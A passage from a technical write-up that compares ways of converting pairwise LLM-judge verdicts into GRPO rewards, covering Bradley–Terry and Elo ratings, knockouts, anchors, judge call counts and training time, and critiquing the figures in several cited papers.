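If the judge compares only A with B and C with D, nothing in the results relates the first pair to the second, so adding 10 to the strengths of both A and B leaves the likelihood unchanged. A fit needs a connected comparison graph, in which a chain of comparisons links every response to every other.

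With a penalty, the code still returns finite numbers, so this failure is hidden. The penalty centers each separate part on zero, so the two winners tie and the two losers tie, even if both responses in one pair are far better than both in the other. A developer should test for connection separately, by starting at one response, following the comparisons and checking that they lead to every other response.

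Some schedules guarantee that the comparison graph is connected. If each member of a group of eight meets at least four different opponents, the graph can't split into two disconnected parts, because each part would need at least five members, for a total of ten.

### Ratings when every pair has a verdict

In a full round robin without repeats, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their number of wins. It can widen some gaps between their scores, but it has no differences in opponents to correct for, so it shouldn't change training much.

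Liu and colleagues found similar results. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on verdicts from a Qwen3-32B judge that compared every pair, with five runs for each way of converting verdicts into rewards. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, policies scored 51.6 with win rates, 52.0 with repeated Elo updates and 51.5 with a Bradley–Terry fit. The standard deviations between runs were 1.0 to 1.5 points. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with GSPO scored 50.9 with Elo and 51.9 with win rates.

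One of their comparisons shows roughly how noisy the scores are. HodgeRank, which finds ratings by least squares, scored 52.5, which is 0.9 points above win rates. When every pair has a verdict, its ratings are wins minus losses, divided by the group size. GRPO turns these into the same advantages as win rates, provided that ties count as half a win. Unless their code treats ties differently, the 0.9-point lead is noise.

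The paper's own method scored 52.9. It ranks the responses greedily, discards the verdicts that contradict the ranking, and sets each response's reward to its wins minus its losses in the remaining verdicts. With one verdict per pair, nothing shows which verdict in a cycle to discard, so the method has the same weakness as the greedy Kemeny repair.

### Elo ratings as rewards

*Reward Reasoning Model* used Elo ratings as rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. The policy wrote eight responses to each question, and the 32-billion-parameter judge compared each response with four randomly drawn opponents. The questions had no answers or reference responses.

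Drawing four opponents for each of eight responses takes 32 judge calls, more than the 28 in a full round robin. If the draws are independent, those 32 matches cover only about 23 of the 28 pairs on average, and the other matches are repeats. *OpenDeepThink* avoids repeats by giving every candidate exactly four opponents and never matching a pair twice, which takes 16 comparisons for a group of eight.

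The policy's accuracy on MMLU-Pro and GPQA rose steadily during training. This shows that a policy can learn from these rewards without labeled answers, but no run used another reward, such as a scalar reward model or win rates, for comparison. The tests also cut answers off at 8,000 tokens, so part of the gain may come from the policy learning to finish within the limit.

The same work does compare judges in direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preferred and rejected responses without computing rewards. The policy scored 55.4 on Arena-Hard when trained with labels from the 32-billion-parameter judge and 51.9 with labels from GPT-4o. This result supports the judge's verdicts but doesn't test the Elo ratings.

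### Elo against a knockout

*Reward Reasoning Model* also compared the two schedules for picking the best of eight answers to MATH questions:

| Judge | Knockout | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| RRM-7B, eight votes per match | 88.7 | 88.8 |
| RRM-32B | 90.0 | 90.3 |
| RRM-32B, eight votes per match | 90.4 | 90.5 |

Elo is ahead in every row, but by too little to matter. If the test used all 5,000 questions in the MATH test set, 0.3 points would be 15 questions. If the two schedules led to different outcomes on 2% of questions, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 0.2 points. The four rows also aren't independent evidence, since the judges chose among the same answers.

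Even a real difference would be weak evidence of how well Elo works as a reward. If the Elo version used the full round robin that the method describes, its winner is usually the answer with the most wins, so the test compares a round robin of 28 matches with a knockout of seven. The test also checks only which answer came first, while policy training uses the ratings of all eight.

### Reasoning Arena: matches while the policy is still writing

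*Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang et al., 2026) uses ratings for problems whose answers a program can check. If all eight responses to a problem are correct, or all are wrong, they get the same reward and provide no training signal for GRPO. The method sends only those groups to a pairwise judge, which compares the written solutions. Other groups keep the program's reward.

Responses take different amounts of time to write, so the code starts the matches before the group is complete:

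1. When a response finishes, the code ranks those already finished by their win rates so far.
2. The new response meets the current best, median and worst, in random order within each prompt. The second and third responses to finish meet whoever is there.
3. The judge picks a winner or declares a tie.
4. Once all matches are over, a penalized Bradley–Terry fit gives each response a strength, and the code rescales the strengths to run from 0 to 1.

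A group of eight takes $1 + 2 + 3 \times 5 = 18$ judge calls. In general, $m$ responses take $3m - 6$ calls. This saves nothing for a group of four, but a group of 16 takes 42 calls instead of 120. The first four responses are all compared with one another and each later one adds three matches, so the comparisons always connect the whole group. The code enters every match twice, once from each side, which makes the penalty equivalent to $c = 0.5$ above.

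Zhou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on science and mathematics problems, with the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath-V2 as judge. The last column averages four sets of competition mathematics problems, GPQA and a programming benchmark:

| Reward | Groups judged | Calls per judged group | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker only | 0% | – | 46.3 |
| Pointwise judge | 100% | 8 | 47.3 |
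| Round robin | 100% | 28 | 51.6 |
| Checker, then pointwise judge | 47% | 8 | 51.3 |
| Checker, then round robin | 45% | 28 | 53.5 |
| Checker, then live matches and ratings | 43% | 18 | 53.9 |

They label the third row ArenaRL, although it compares every pair instead of running ArenaRL's seeded knockout.

The clearest result is that judging the groups in which the checker gives every response the same score helps a lot. Policies trained with two other judge models also did much better than the policy trained with the checker alone. The comparison with pointwise scoring is less conclusive. The pointwise judge in the fourth row could give only 0, 0.5 or 1, mainly for correctness, and the responses in each group were already all correct or all wrong, so many of its scores must have been tied.

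The last two rows show that live matches can replace a round robin without an obvious loss. The live version did better on four of the six benchmarks and about three points worse on the other two, so the 0.4-point lead is probably noise. The live version changes both how opponents are chosen and how results are turned into rewards. No experiment used raw win rates on the live matches, so the contribution of the Bradley–Terry fit is unknown. It may be small, because most late responses meet one strong, one middling and one weak opponent, which already makes their win rates fairly comparable.

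One published verdict is a reason for caution about what these matches reward. The judge compared two wrong answers to a counting problem, 20 and 41, and preferred 20 partly because it is closer to the correct answer, 27. The judge also credited that response for deriving a pattern from small cases, but the pattern was false.

### Ratings and real cycles

A rating places every response on a single scale, so it can't represent a real cycle. If the judge consistently prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the fit rates all three equally and gives each a 50% chance of winning any match, no matter how many votes are collected.

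That is a reasonable compromise for a full round robin. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues for preferences that depend on something the model doesn't observe, such as which criterion a judge applies. The proof shows that if the training pairs are drawn uniformly, the Bradley–Terry scores rank options by their average chance of winning.

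When the judge compares only some of the pairs, the choice of pairs can determine the ranking. For example, if the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, leaving out the comparison between A and C gives the ranking A, B, C. Leaving out A and B gives B, C, A, and leaving out B and C gives C, A, B. The fit doesn't show the cycle in any of these cases, because the two remaining verdicts are consistent with each other.

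Liu and colleagues found cycles in 5.0% of sets of four responses with GPT-5.2 as judge and 8.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Each set contained one good response and three that annotators had rejected, so cycles may be more common in a group of responses from a single policy.

Yan and colleagues use an extension of Elo that gives each player extra numbers to describe cycles, where A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. GRPO still needs one reward per response, so the extra numbers could only help predict the missing matches. For a group of eight responses, the smallest version has 24 numbers to estimate from at most 28 pairs, which is too many when each pair has only one verdict.

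### Choosing opponents of similar strength

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information that a match gives about the difference in strength between two responses is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the first response wins. An even match gives 0.25. If one response's strength is higher by 4, it wins 98% of the time and the match gives only 0.018, so an even match is about 14 times as informative.

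Matching similar responses therefore saves the most comparisons when a group contains large differences in quality. The Swiss system does this by pairing responses with similar records. In *PsychePass* (2026), which ranks models on their skill as therapists, four Swiss rounds used about half the comparisons of a round robin and gave nearly the same ranking. But responses from one policy vary less in quality than different models do. When all the responses are close, random matches are already nearly even, so careful pairing helps little.

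Small groups limit the savings too, because the first matches have to establish which responses are similar. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines Swiss pairing with a penalized Bradley–Terry fit. Its schedule uses 20 of the 28 possible comparisons for eight responses, and all 15 for six. The rounds also have to run one after another, as in a knockout.

Wu and colleagues trained programming agents this way, with the policy judging its own failed attempts. In the fit, a strong preference counts as three wins and a slight preference counts as one. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, a 14-billion-parameter agent solved 33.2% of tasks, compared with 31.0% when training used only the test results. Random rewards of the same size gave 30.9%, so the judge's preferences seem to carry information. Wu and colleagues did not test a full round robin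 or raw win rates, so it is unclear whether the pairing and the fit helped.

They also set ratings within half a standard deviation of the group mean to zero. The code standardizes the ratings first, so this doesn't filter out negligible differences. The three Elo ratings from the cycle, which differ by about two points, would all stay nonzero.

The best pairing also depends on which ratings matter. Yan and colleagues want to find only the strongest player, so their algorithm keeps a list of players that could still be the best and matches the two whose difference is least certain. In policy training, this would give poor estimates for the weaker responses, whose rewards GRPO also uses. Judges are also least consistent and most sensitive to presentation order when two responses are close. If order decides an even match, the result carries no information about quality, even if the match is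 highly informative according to the formula.

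## Judge calls, training time and results with the same judge

The table compares the number of judge calls per prompt when the judge gives a single verdict or score each time. The last column shows how many rounds of calls have to run one after another for a group of eight.

| Conversion | Calls for $m$ responses | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Rounds in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scores | $m$ | 8 | 16 | 1 |
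| One anchor | $m$ | 8 | 16 | 1 |
| Eight anchors | $8m$ | 64 | 128 | 1 |
| Round robin | $m(m-1)/2$ | 28 | 120 | 1 |
| Knockout | $m-1$ | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Seeded knockout | $2m-2$ | 14 | 30 | 4 |
| Four random opponents each | $4m$ | 32 | 64 | 1 |

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the calls in every row except the first, since a pointwise prompt has no order to swap. Voting multiplies the calls by the number of votes. A round robin of eight responses takes 140 calls with five votes per pair, or 280 with five votes in each order.

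The last row shows the schedule that *Reward Reasoning Model* used for its Elo ratings. It takes more judge calls than a full round robin in a group of eight and the same number in a group of nine, so random opponents save calls only in groups of ten or more.

### Tokens and waiting time

Each pairwise call also generates more text. In the 8-billion-parameter experiments by Whitehouse and colleagues, most pairwise judges settled at about 500 tokens of reasoning per call, while the pointwise judge generated 300 to 400 because it had nothing to compare. At these lengths, a round robin of eight responses takes 3.5 times as many calls as pointwise scoring but generates five times as much text, about 14,000 tokens per prompt compared with about 2,800.

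A pairwise judge also reads a second response in each call. If each response is 1,000 tokens long, pointwise scoring reads 8,000 tokens of responses per group. A round robin reads 56,000, because each response appears in seven comparisons. For research reports of 10,000 tokens, a round robin reads 560,000. A model reads faster than it writes because it can process all the input tokens in parallel, but with responses this long the reading can still take longer than the reasoning.

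The judge's size matters as much as the schedule, because computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter policy writes eight responses of 1,000 tokens and a 32-billion-parameter judge compares every pair. The judge's reasoning then takes about seven times as much computation as writing the responses, or about 1.4 times as much with pointwise scoring.

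Waiting time depends on how many calls the hardware can run at once. If each call takes 10 seconds and hardware is unlimited, a round robin for a group of eight takes 10 seconds, a knockout takes 30 and a seeded knockout takes 40. If the server can run only seven calls at a time, the round robin needs four batches and also takes 40 seconds. A training step covers many prompts, so when one group's knockout leaves capacity unused, the server can run matches from other groups.

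*Pref-GRPO* gives measured times for judging images. Each training step covered four groups, and the judge ran on four GPUs of its own:

| Reward | Group size | Judge requests per step | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 8 | 32 | 3 |
| Pointwise | 16 | 64 | 5 |
| Round robin | 8 | 112 | 7 |
| Round robin | 12 | 264 | 14 |
| Round robin | 16 | 480 | 22 |

With groups of 16, the round robin made 7.5 times as many requests as pointwise scoring and took 4.4 times as long. The paper gives 3.1, but that is the ratio of 22 seconds for this round robin to seven seconds for a round robin of eight. Running requests in parallel therefore avoids some of the added time. The remaining delay matters less if the whole training step is long, but the comparison leaves out the step's length.

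### One judge, several conversions

In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues trained policies with the same judge but different ways of converting its judgments into rewards. They trained a scalar reward model and a reasoning judge from the same base model, at both 3 and 8 billion parameters, on the same labels from HelpSteer3, a set of 40,500 preference pairs with annotators' written reasons. The judge also learned to write those reasons, through imitation rather than reinforcement learning. The scalar model never saw them, so any advantage the judge has over it could come partly from this extra information.

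The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the researchers first fine-tuned on 6,000 examples and then trained with GRPO on 7,500 prompts, in groups of eight. From each run they kept the checkpoint that did best on 500 validation prompts. These are the results for a policy that reasons before it answers, with reward models of 8 billion parameters:

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
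|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Judge's probability, one anchor | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| The same, without reasoning | 35.1 | 8.0 | 50.1 | 52.9 | 43.6 |
| Round robin | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Round robin, eight votes | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 57.3 | 47.4 |
| Eight anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
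| Eight anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

Direct preference optimization on the same preference pairs reached 29.8 on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO, a variant of it, reached 31.2.

The pattern held in all six settings, which is stronger evidence than a single three-point gap on AlpacaEval 2 would be. The settings were both sizes of reward model, each with and without reasoning by the policy, and a Qwen2.5-7B policy with and without reasoning. On average, replacing the scalar model with the judge's probability raised the score by 1.8 points. Replacing the probability with round-robin wins added another 4.0 points, and replacing it with wins against eight anchors added 3.9, both without voting. So most of the reasoning judge's benefit appeared only when the conversion used its verdicts.

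The gains were smaller on general knowledge. Training with the scalar model lowered the policy's MMLU-Redux score from 55.4 to 52.7. The round robin and the anchors without voting left the score about the same, and only the versions with eight votes clearly improved it.

### Training hours

The next table adds the total training time for the same runs. The numbers of calls follow from the group size, the anchors and the votes:

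| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training hours | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 8, without reasoning | 8.2 | 33.2 |
| Judge's probability, one anchor | 8 | 10.5 | 35.8 |
| Round robin | 28 | 13.2 | 38.7 |
| Eight anchors | 64 | 10.6 | 39.4 |
| Round robin, eight votes | 224 | 15.2 | 40.0 |
| Eight anchors, eight votes | 512 | 11.8 | 41.3 |

Wang and colleagues present anchors as a way to use fewer judge calls than a round robin, but their count of the calls doesn't support this. They count $m(m-1)/2$ calls for a round robin and label this order $m \log m$. It is order $m^2$, so doubling a large group roughly quadruples the calls. The error is easy to miss in small groups. For 8 responses, $m \log_2 m$ is 24, close to the true 28. For 64 responses, it is 384, while a round robin takes 2,016 calls.

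They also say that anchors typically need fewer calls in practice, but this isn't true in their main setting, as the section on anchors showed. Eight anchors need fewer calls than a round robin only in groups of 18 or more.

Training with anchors was nevertheless 2.6 hours shorter. The scores in the timing comparison match those from the runs with eight anchors, so the timed runs presumably made 64 calls per prompt. Engineering probably explains the shorter time. Eight copies of the judge ran on eight GPUs, and the code sent them requests while the policy continued training, so much of the judging added no time. The researchers also generated the anchors in advance, which took about an hour on 16 GPUs and left about nine hours for training. The probability baseline had to generate a new reference answer for each prompt during training.

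This explains why anchors took no longer than the baseline, but not why the round robin took longest. One likely reason is that a comparison with a stored anchor can start as soon as a response is finished, while a round-robin comparison has to wait for two responses. In a group of eight, seven of the 28 comparisons can't start until the last response is finished. The ranking arithmetic takes about half a millisecond per batch, which is too little to explain the difference.

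Voting also added less time than one would expect from the number of calls. Eight votes per comparison added two hours to the round robin and 1.2 hours to the anchors. All eight votes used the same input, so a server can process the two responses once and then generate eight judgments. But because the responses appear in the same order each time, voting doesn't remove position bias. Four votes in each order would balance it, but the server would have to process the responses a second time.

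These hours come from a setup with plenty of capacity for a small judge. If the judge were four times as large and ran on the same eight GPUs, its calls might no longer finish within the time the policy's training already takes, and the number of calls would then matter much more.

### The compute-matched test

Round robins and multiple anchors might win simply because they use more judge calls than the probability baseline. To test this, Wang and colleagues gave the baseline more judgments per response, using the 3-billion-parameter judge, and combined them by majority vote or by averaging the probabilities:

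| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One anchor, single probability | 31.4 | 50.2 | 52.4 | 44.8 |
| One anchor, majority vote | 32.8 | 52.1 | 52.8 | 45.2 |
| One anchor, averaged probabilities | 30.1 | 51.4 | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| Round robin | 36.4 | 55.6 | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| Eight anchors | 35.8 | 56.8 | 55.0 | 46.4 |

The paper reports that the strengthened baselines used the same number of calls as its own methods. That can't be exact, because a round robin of eight takes 28 calls and eight anchors take 64. Whether the baselines used 28 or 64, the round robin did better without using more calls. The result for eight anchors is less certain, because they may have used more than twice as many calls as the baselines.

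Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how their methods combine the verdicts. More specifically, judge calls may help more when they bring in new opponents. The strengthened baseline used repeated judge calls to compare each response with the same anchor, then took a majority vote, which still gives only two possible rewards. The round robin compared each response with seven different opponents. On MATH-500, though, its lead over majority voting was only two problems out of 500.

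### A pointwise judge against four random opponents

A pointwise judge avoids most of this extra computation, so it is the better choice if its scores train the policy equally well. To test this, Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from the WebInstruct dataset with three rewards: scores from their 32-billion-parameter pointwise judge, ratings from the 32-billion-parameter judge of *Reward Reasoning Model*, and scores from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar reward model.

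The pointwise judge produced the best policy, raising accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 47.9% to 54.0%. With a 14-billion-parameter policy, it raised accuracy from 53.3% to 65.0% on MMLU-Pro and from 31.3% to 44.9% on GPQA. Training with the correct answers, on four times as much data, had given 66.6% on MMLU-Pro and 43.4% on GPQA. A reward from a judge without access to the correct answers therefore gave results close to those of a reward that uses them, at least on questions with definite answers.

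Song and colleagues count eight judge calls per prompt for pointwise scoring, a quarter of the 32 they count for the pairwise judge. That ratio depends on the pairwise schedule they chose. A full round robin would have taken 28 calls and a knockout seven, one fewer than pointwise scoring. Their discussion of earlier work says a knockout takes on the order of $n \log n$ comparisons, but it takes only $n-1$. Their count also assumes groups of eight, while their training settings list four responses per prompt. With four responses, pointwise scoring takes four calls and a full round robin six.

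The experiment doesn't show which part of the change helped, because the two judges had different training data as well as different ways of producing rewards. Oddly, the pairwise judge was more accurate on benchmarks, scoring 85.4% on RM-Bench and 76.0% on JudgeBench, 5.8 and 1.4 points above the pointwise judge with a single score. Perhaps ratings from a few random opponents lost some of this accuracy, or perhaps the pointwise judge was better on this policy's responses. Converting the pairwise judge's verdicts in a second way would have helped to separate these explanations.

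### Is it the judge or the ranking?

One way to isolate the effect of ranking is to keep a reward model's scores and change only how they become rewards. This takes no additional judge calls, because the scores already determine the winner of every pair. *Pref-GRPO* did this with UnifiedReward, a pointwise reward model for images, and also trained with verdicts from a pairwise judge that reasons in text. UniGenBench and GenEval both test how well the images match the prompt:

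| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| Pointwise scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| The same scores as win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

On UniGenBench, the policy trained with the pairwise judge scored 5.8 points higher than the one trained on raw scores. Ranking the same scores accounts for 0.7 of those points, and changing the judge accounts for the other 5.1. On GenEval, ranking accounts for about a quarter of the gain.

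The paper calls relative comparison the key stabilizing factor, mainly because of how the images looked. Training on raw scores made the images drift toward an unnaturally dark style, and training on win rates computed from the same scores largely prevented this. Win rates also led to a higher average UnifiedReward score, 3.20 compared with 3.14, although the raw-score policy was trained to maximize that score directly. Relative comparison therefore seems to protect against this kind of drift, but most of the benchmark improvement came from the better judge.

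Randomly reversing 10% of the pairwise judge's verdicts lowered the policy's UniGenBench score from 69.46 to 67.92. This drop is about twice the gain from ranking UnifiedReward's scores. The policy still did much better than either policy trained with UnifiedReward.

For language models, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, likewise kept an ordinary scalar reward model and replaced its scores with ranks. If $\rho_i$ is the rank of response $i$, with 1 for the best, its advantage is

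$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4(\rho_i-1)}{m-1}$$

Based on ranks, scores of 8, 7.1, 7 and 3 give advantages of 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2. Standard GRPO would give 0.89, 0.43, 0.38 and −1.70. With ranks, the two middle responses get advantages of opposite signs, although their scores are nearly equal.

Choi and colleagues trained rank-based policies of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarization and chat, sampling eight answers per prompt. GPT-5 compared their answers with those of policies trained by standard GRPO for the same number of steps. At the end of training, the rank-based policies won about 54% of the comparisons, averaged over the three sizes, both tasks and three sampling temperatures. They also reached the GRPO policies' best validation reward in roughly half the steps.

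The speed may have another cause. For a group of $m$ responses, the average squared advantage under the new formula is

$$\frac{4(m+1)}{3(m-1)}$$

while in standard GRPO it is 1. In a group of eight, this comes to 1.71, so the advantages are about 31% larger than GRPO would give for the same ranks. Optimizers that rescale the gradient, such as Adam, cancel much of this difference, but the penalty for drifting from the reference model still counts for less relative to the reward. The rank-based policies did drift faster. To separate the two effects, one could feed the ranks into standard GRPO, which would keep the even spacing and remove the additional size. Choi and colleagues didn't run this test.

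Both experiments suggest that ranking by itself has a small to modest effect. They also cast some doubt on the claim that a reward must preserve gaps in quality. Discarding the gaps between a scalar model's scores did no visible harm, perhaps because they were too unreliable to be useful. The larger gain in *RRC* doesn't contradict this, because its baseline was a reasoning judge's nearly saturated probability, which is a particularly poor score. *RRC* didn't test ranks of the scalar model's scores, although that would have required no additional judge calls. *ArenaRL* and *Tournament-GRPO* didn't test this either. Anyone who claims that a pairwise judge is worth the compute it uses should include such ranks as a baseline.

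### Choosing a conversion

A developer first has to choose between a pointwise and a pairwise judge, and can test both on a few hundred labeled pairs of the policy's own responses, giving half credit for ties and for verdicts that change with the order of the responses. By this measure, neither form was clearly better among the larger judges compared earlier. The 8-billion-parameter judges of Whitehouse and colleagues also scored about the same on PPE Correctness, at 58.5% for the pointwise judge and 58.8% for the pairwise one. On JudgeBench, the pointwise judge led by 4.4 points at 8 billion parameters and the pairwise judge by 2.4 points at 70 billion, but with 350 pairs, neither lead is conclusive.

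If pointwise and pairwise judges are about equally accurate, pointwise scoring with two or three scores per response is a sensible default because each call takes less compute. The extra compute for pairwise comparisons is easier to justify if many groups still end in ties or the pairwise judge is clearly more accurate.

For pairwise judges, group size decides most of the rest. In a group of four, a full round robin is so cheap that there is little to save. In a group of eight it is often still affordable, and a seeded knockout halves the number of calls. In a group of 16, a seeded knockout, two or three well-chosen anchors, or a connected schedule with ratings makes more sense. The table shows several ways to spend about 30 calls on one prompt:

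| Group size | Conversion | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Pointwise, four scores per response | 32 |
| 8 | Four anchors | 32 |
| 8 | Round robin | 28 |
| 8 | Seeded knockout, both orders | 28 |
| 16 | Pointwise, two scores per response | 32 |
| 16 | Two anchors | 32 |
| 16 | Seeded knockout, one order | 30 |

The larger group is worth trying if the policy writes short responses, since group size mattered more than the schedule in *ArenaRL*. If each response requires an hour of tool use, generating the responses takes far longer than judging them, so a smaller group with more comparisons per response is the better choice.

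Methods in which the judge reads each response only a few times are better suited to long responses. These include pointwise scoring, a single anchor with graded verdicts, and a knockout. A pairwise judge also needs room in its context for both responses and its reasoning. With a single anchor, putting the anchor first in every prompt can save computation. Much inference software can cache its processing of text shared at the start of several prompts, so it would process the anchor only once per group. However, this fixed order risks the saturation described earlier.

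The best use of leftover judge calls depends on the judge's errors. If its verdicts often change with the order of the responses, the first priority is judging each pair in both orders. If they vary at random, the compute-matched test suggests that comparing responses with new opponents is probably better than collecting more votes on the same pairs. A single knockout is a poor choice for a noisy judge. If the judge is barely better than chance on the policy's responses, training it or using a stronger model is better than making more calls, because no schedule can add information that the verdicts don't contain.

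Before starting a long run, a developer should time a few dozen training steps with each candidate method on the actual hardware, because the number of judge calls alone is not a reliable guide to training time. In *RRC*, the method with 64 calls finished earlier than the one with 28.

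## Combining these rewards with others and detecting failure during training

A scalar reward model scores each response on its own, so a developer can store the score and compare it with scores from other groups. A round-robin win rate of 0.71 only means that a response beat five of seven particular rivals. That is enough for GRPO's update, which uses only differences within a group. But developers also use rewards to choose prompts, combine several goals and check whether the policy is improving, and for these uses it matters that win rates from different groups aren't directly comparable.

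### What a ranking within the group can't do

In this table, "ranking within the group" covers round robins, knockouts, ratings and comparisons with anchors from the current policy. The last column shows whether GRPO would have discarded the information anyway.

| Use of the reward | Pointwise scores | Fixed anchors | Ranking within the group | Does GRPO discard it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
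| Comparing prompts | Roughly | Relative to each anchor | No | Yes, in the update |
| Dropping prompts that are too easy or too hard | Yes | Yes | No | No, filtering comes first |
| Training a value function | Yes | Yes | Barely | GRPO has none |
| Setting a quality threshold | Roughly | Relative to each anchor | No | Yes, in the update |
| Plotting progress | Yes | Until rewards saturate | No | No, the code can log raw rewards |

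GRPO reinforces the best of eight terrible responses as strongly as the best of eight excellent ones, even with scalar rewards. A quality threshold therefore matters only outside the policy update, such as when a developer saves good responses for later fine-tuning.

Choosing training prompts is a more common need. To teach Beam when to admit it didn't know an answer, Reflection rewarded correct answers with 1, abstentions with 0.5 and wrong answers with 0. It sampled 16 responses per question and dropped questions on which all 16 had the same reward. It then sorted the rest into five bands by mean reward and drew equally from each. Round-robin rewards always average one half, so they would put every question in the middle band, but win rates against fixed anchors would work.

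The value function is the extra model that proximal policy optimization trains to predict the final reward from the prompt and the response so far. With round-robin rewards, the right prediction before the first word is always 0.5, so the value function can't learn that some prompts are harder than others. It can still learn that a bad opening lowers the win rate, but the correct prediction keeps changing during training, because the same response wins less often as the responses it is compared with improve. Fixed anchors avoid this problem, and Lei and colleagues used them with proximal policy optimization.

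Round-robin rewards can't show whether a policy is improving. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on these rewards and tracked its progress by comparing its responses with GPT-4o's.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends pointwise rewards for reinforcement learning because developers can reuse them and combine them with other terms. This argument is good for pipelines that filter data or store responses but weaker for plain GRPO, which discards the rewards after each step.

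### Scalar rewards across prompts

Scalar rewards are not fully comparable across prompts. As with pointwise judges, training on pairs determines them only up to a constant for each prompt, because the constant cancels from the loss. A reward model could score condolence letters between −2 and 1 and equally good recipes between 4 and 7, so a threshold of 3 would keep every recipe and no letters. The constants probably vary less than this in practice because the same weights serve all prompts, but the loss doesn't force them to be equal.

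A developer can remove the constant by scoring one reference response per prompt and subtracting its score from those of the other responses. Scores are then comparable across prompts to the extent that the reference responses are equally good.

### GRPO without the standard deviation

Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so groups with larger differences in reward have more influence on the policy. The last response gets an advantage of −3.25 in a group with scores of 8, 7, 7 and 3, but only −0.075 in a group with scores of 7, 7, 7 and 6.9. Standard GRPO would give −1.69 and −1.73.

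Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation restores information about how much responses differ only if the conversion from verdicts to rewards preserved it. A round robin that ranks four responses without a cycle gives advantages of 0.5, 0.17, −0.17 and −0.5, whether the responses differ greatly or hardly at all. The change helps more when responses are compared with a single anchor. If seven of eight responses beat the anchor, standard GRPO gives the loser an advantage of −2.65, while the variant without the division gives it −0.875, so a single wrong verdict does less damage.

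The drawback is that the reward's scale now matters. Scores from 0 to 10 can give advantages ten times as large as win rates from 0 to 1, so a developer who switches conversions has to readjust the learning rate or the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

### Adding a reward for correct format

The scale of the pairwise reward also matters in standard GRPO once the code adds a second reward. In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues multiply each response's wins by 0.1 and, for policies that reason before answering, add 1 if the response has the required tags around its reasoning and answer. In a group of eight, even the best response gets only 0.7 without the tags, which is less than the 1.0 the worst response gets with them.

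Suppose the verdicts contain no cycle and only the best response is badly formatted. Its advantage depends heavily on the multiplier:

| Multiplier | Best response, badly formatted | Second best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2.49 | 0.89 | −0.18 |
| 0.1 | −1.93 | 1.38 | −0.83 |
| 1 | 1.24 | 1.24 | −1.59 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 1.11 | −1.53 |
| No format reward | 1.53 | 1.09 | −1.53 |

If all eight responses are well formatted, GRPO cancels both the multiplier and the added 1. The policy learns the format first, and after that only the wins affect its training, so a small multiplier does little harm.

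Wang and colleagues tested reward multipliers from 0.05 to 10. Results were stable up to 0.5 and gradually worsened above 1. They suggest large multipliers amplify noise and make the normalization unstable. But a multiplier enlarges noise and real differences equally, and GRPO divides both by the same factor, as their own proof shows. The tiny constant in the denominator can't explain the decline either, since it matters less when rewards are larger.

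The format reward is a more likely explanation for the decline. Correct format outweighs any number of wins when the multiplier is below 1/7, but a single extra win outweighs correct format when the multiplier is above 1, so training then does little to teach the policy to use the tags. Plotting the share of well-formatted responses for each multiplier would be an easy way to check this. Without a format reward, all the multipliers should give the same results apart from random variation, so if the published test had no format reward, the decline is probably noise.

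### Normalizing each reward separately

*GDPO* (2026) normalizes each reward within the group before adding them up, so the multiplier cancels even when formats differ. In the example above, the best response gets 1.53 for its wins and −2.65 for its format, a total of −1.12. The second best gets 1.47 and the worst −1.15. The code then rescales these totals over the whole batch. According to the paper, this also prevented a collapse that occurred with standard GRPO on mathematical reasoning. However, a rare fault gets a very large penalty, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies it.

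*CorrGRPO* (2026) addresses a different effect of scale. For two rewards $u$ and $v$, standard GRPO divides by the square root of

$$\text{Var}(u+v) = \text{Var}(u)+\text{Var}(v)+2\,\text{Cov}(u,v)$$

A reward on a large scale can dominate this sum even if it is only weakly related to the others. *CorrGRPO* replaces the covariances with correlations, which don't depend on scale. All responses in a group still share one denominator, though, so this changes how much weight the group gets in training but not which of its responses training reinforces. It therefore wouldn't help the best response in the example.

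### Penalties for length and other faults

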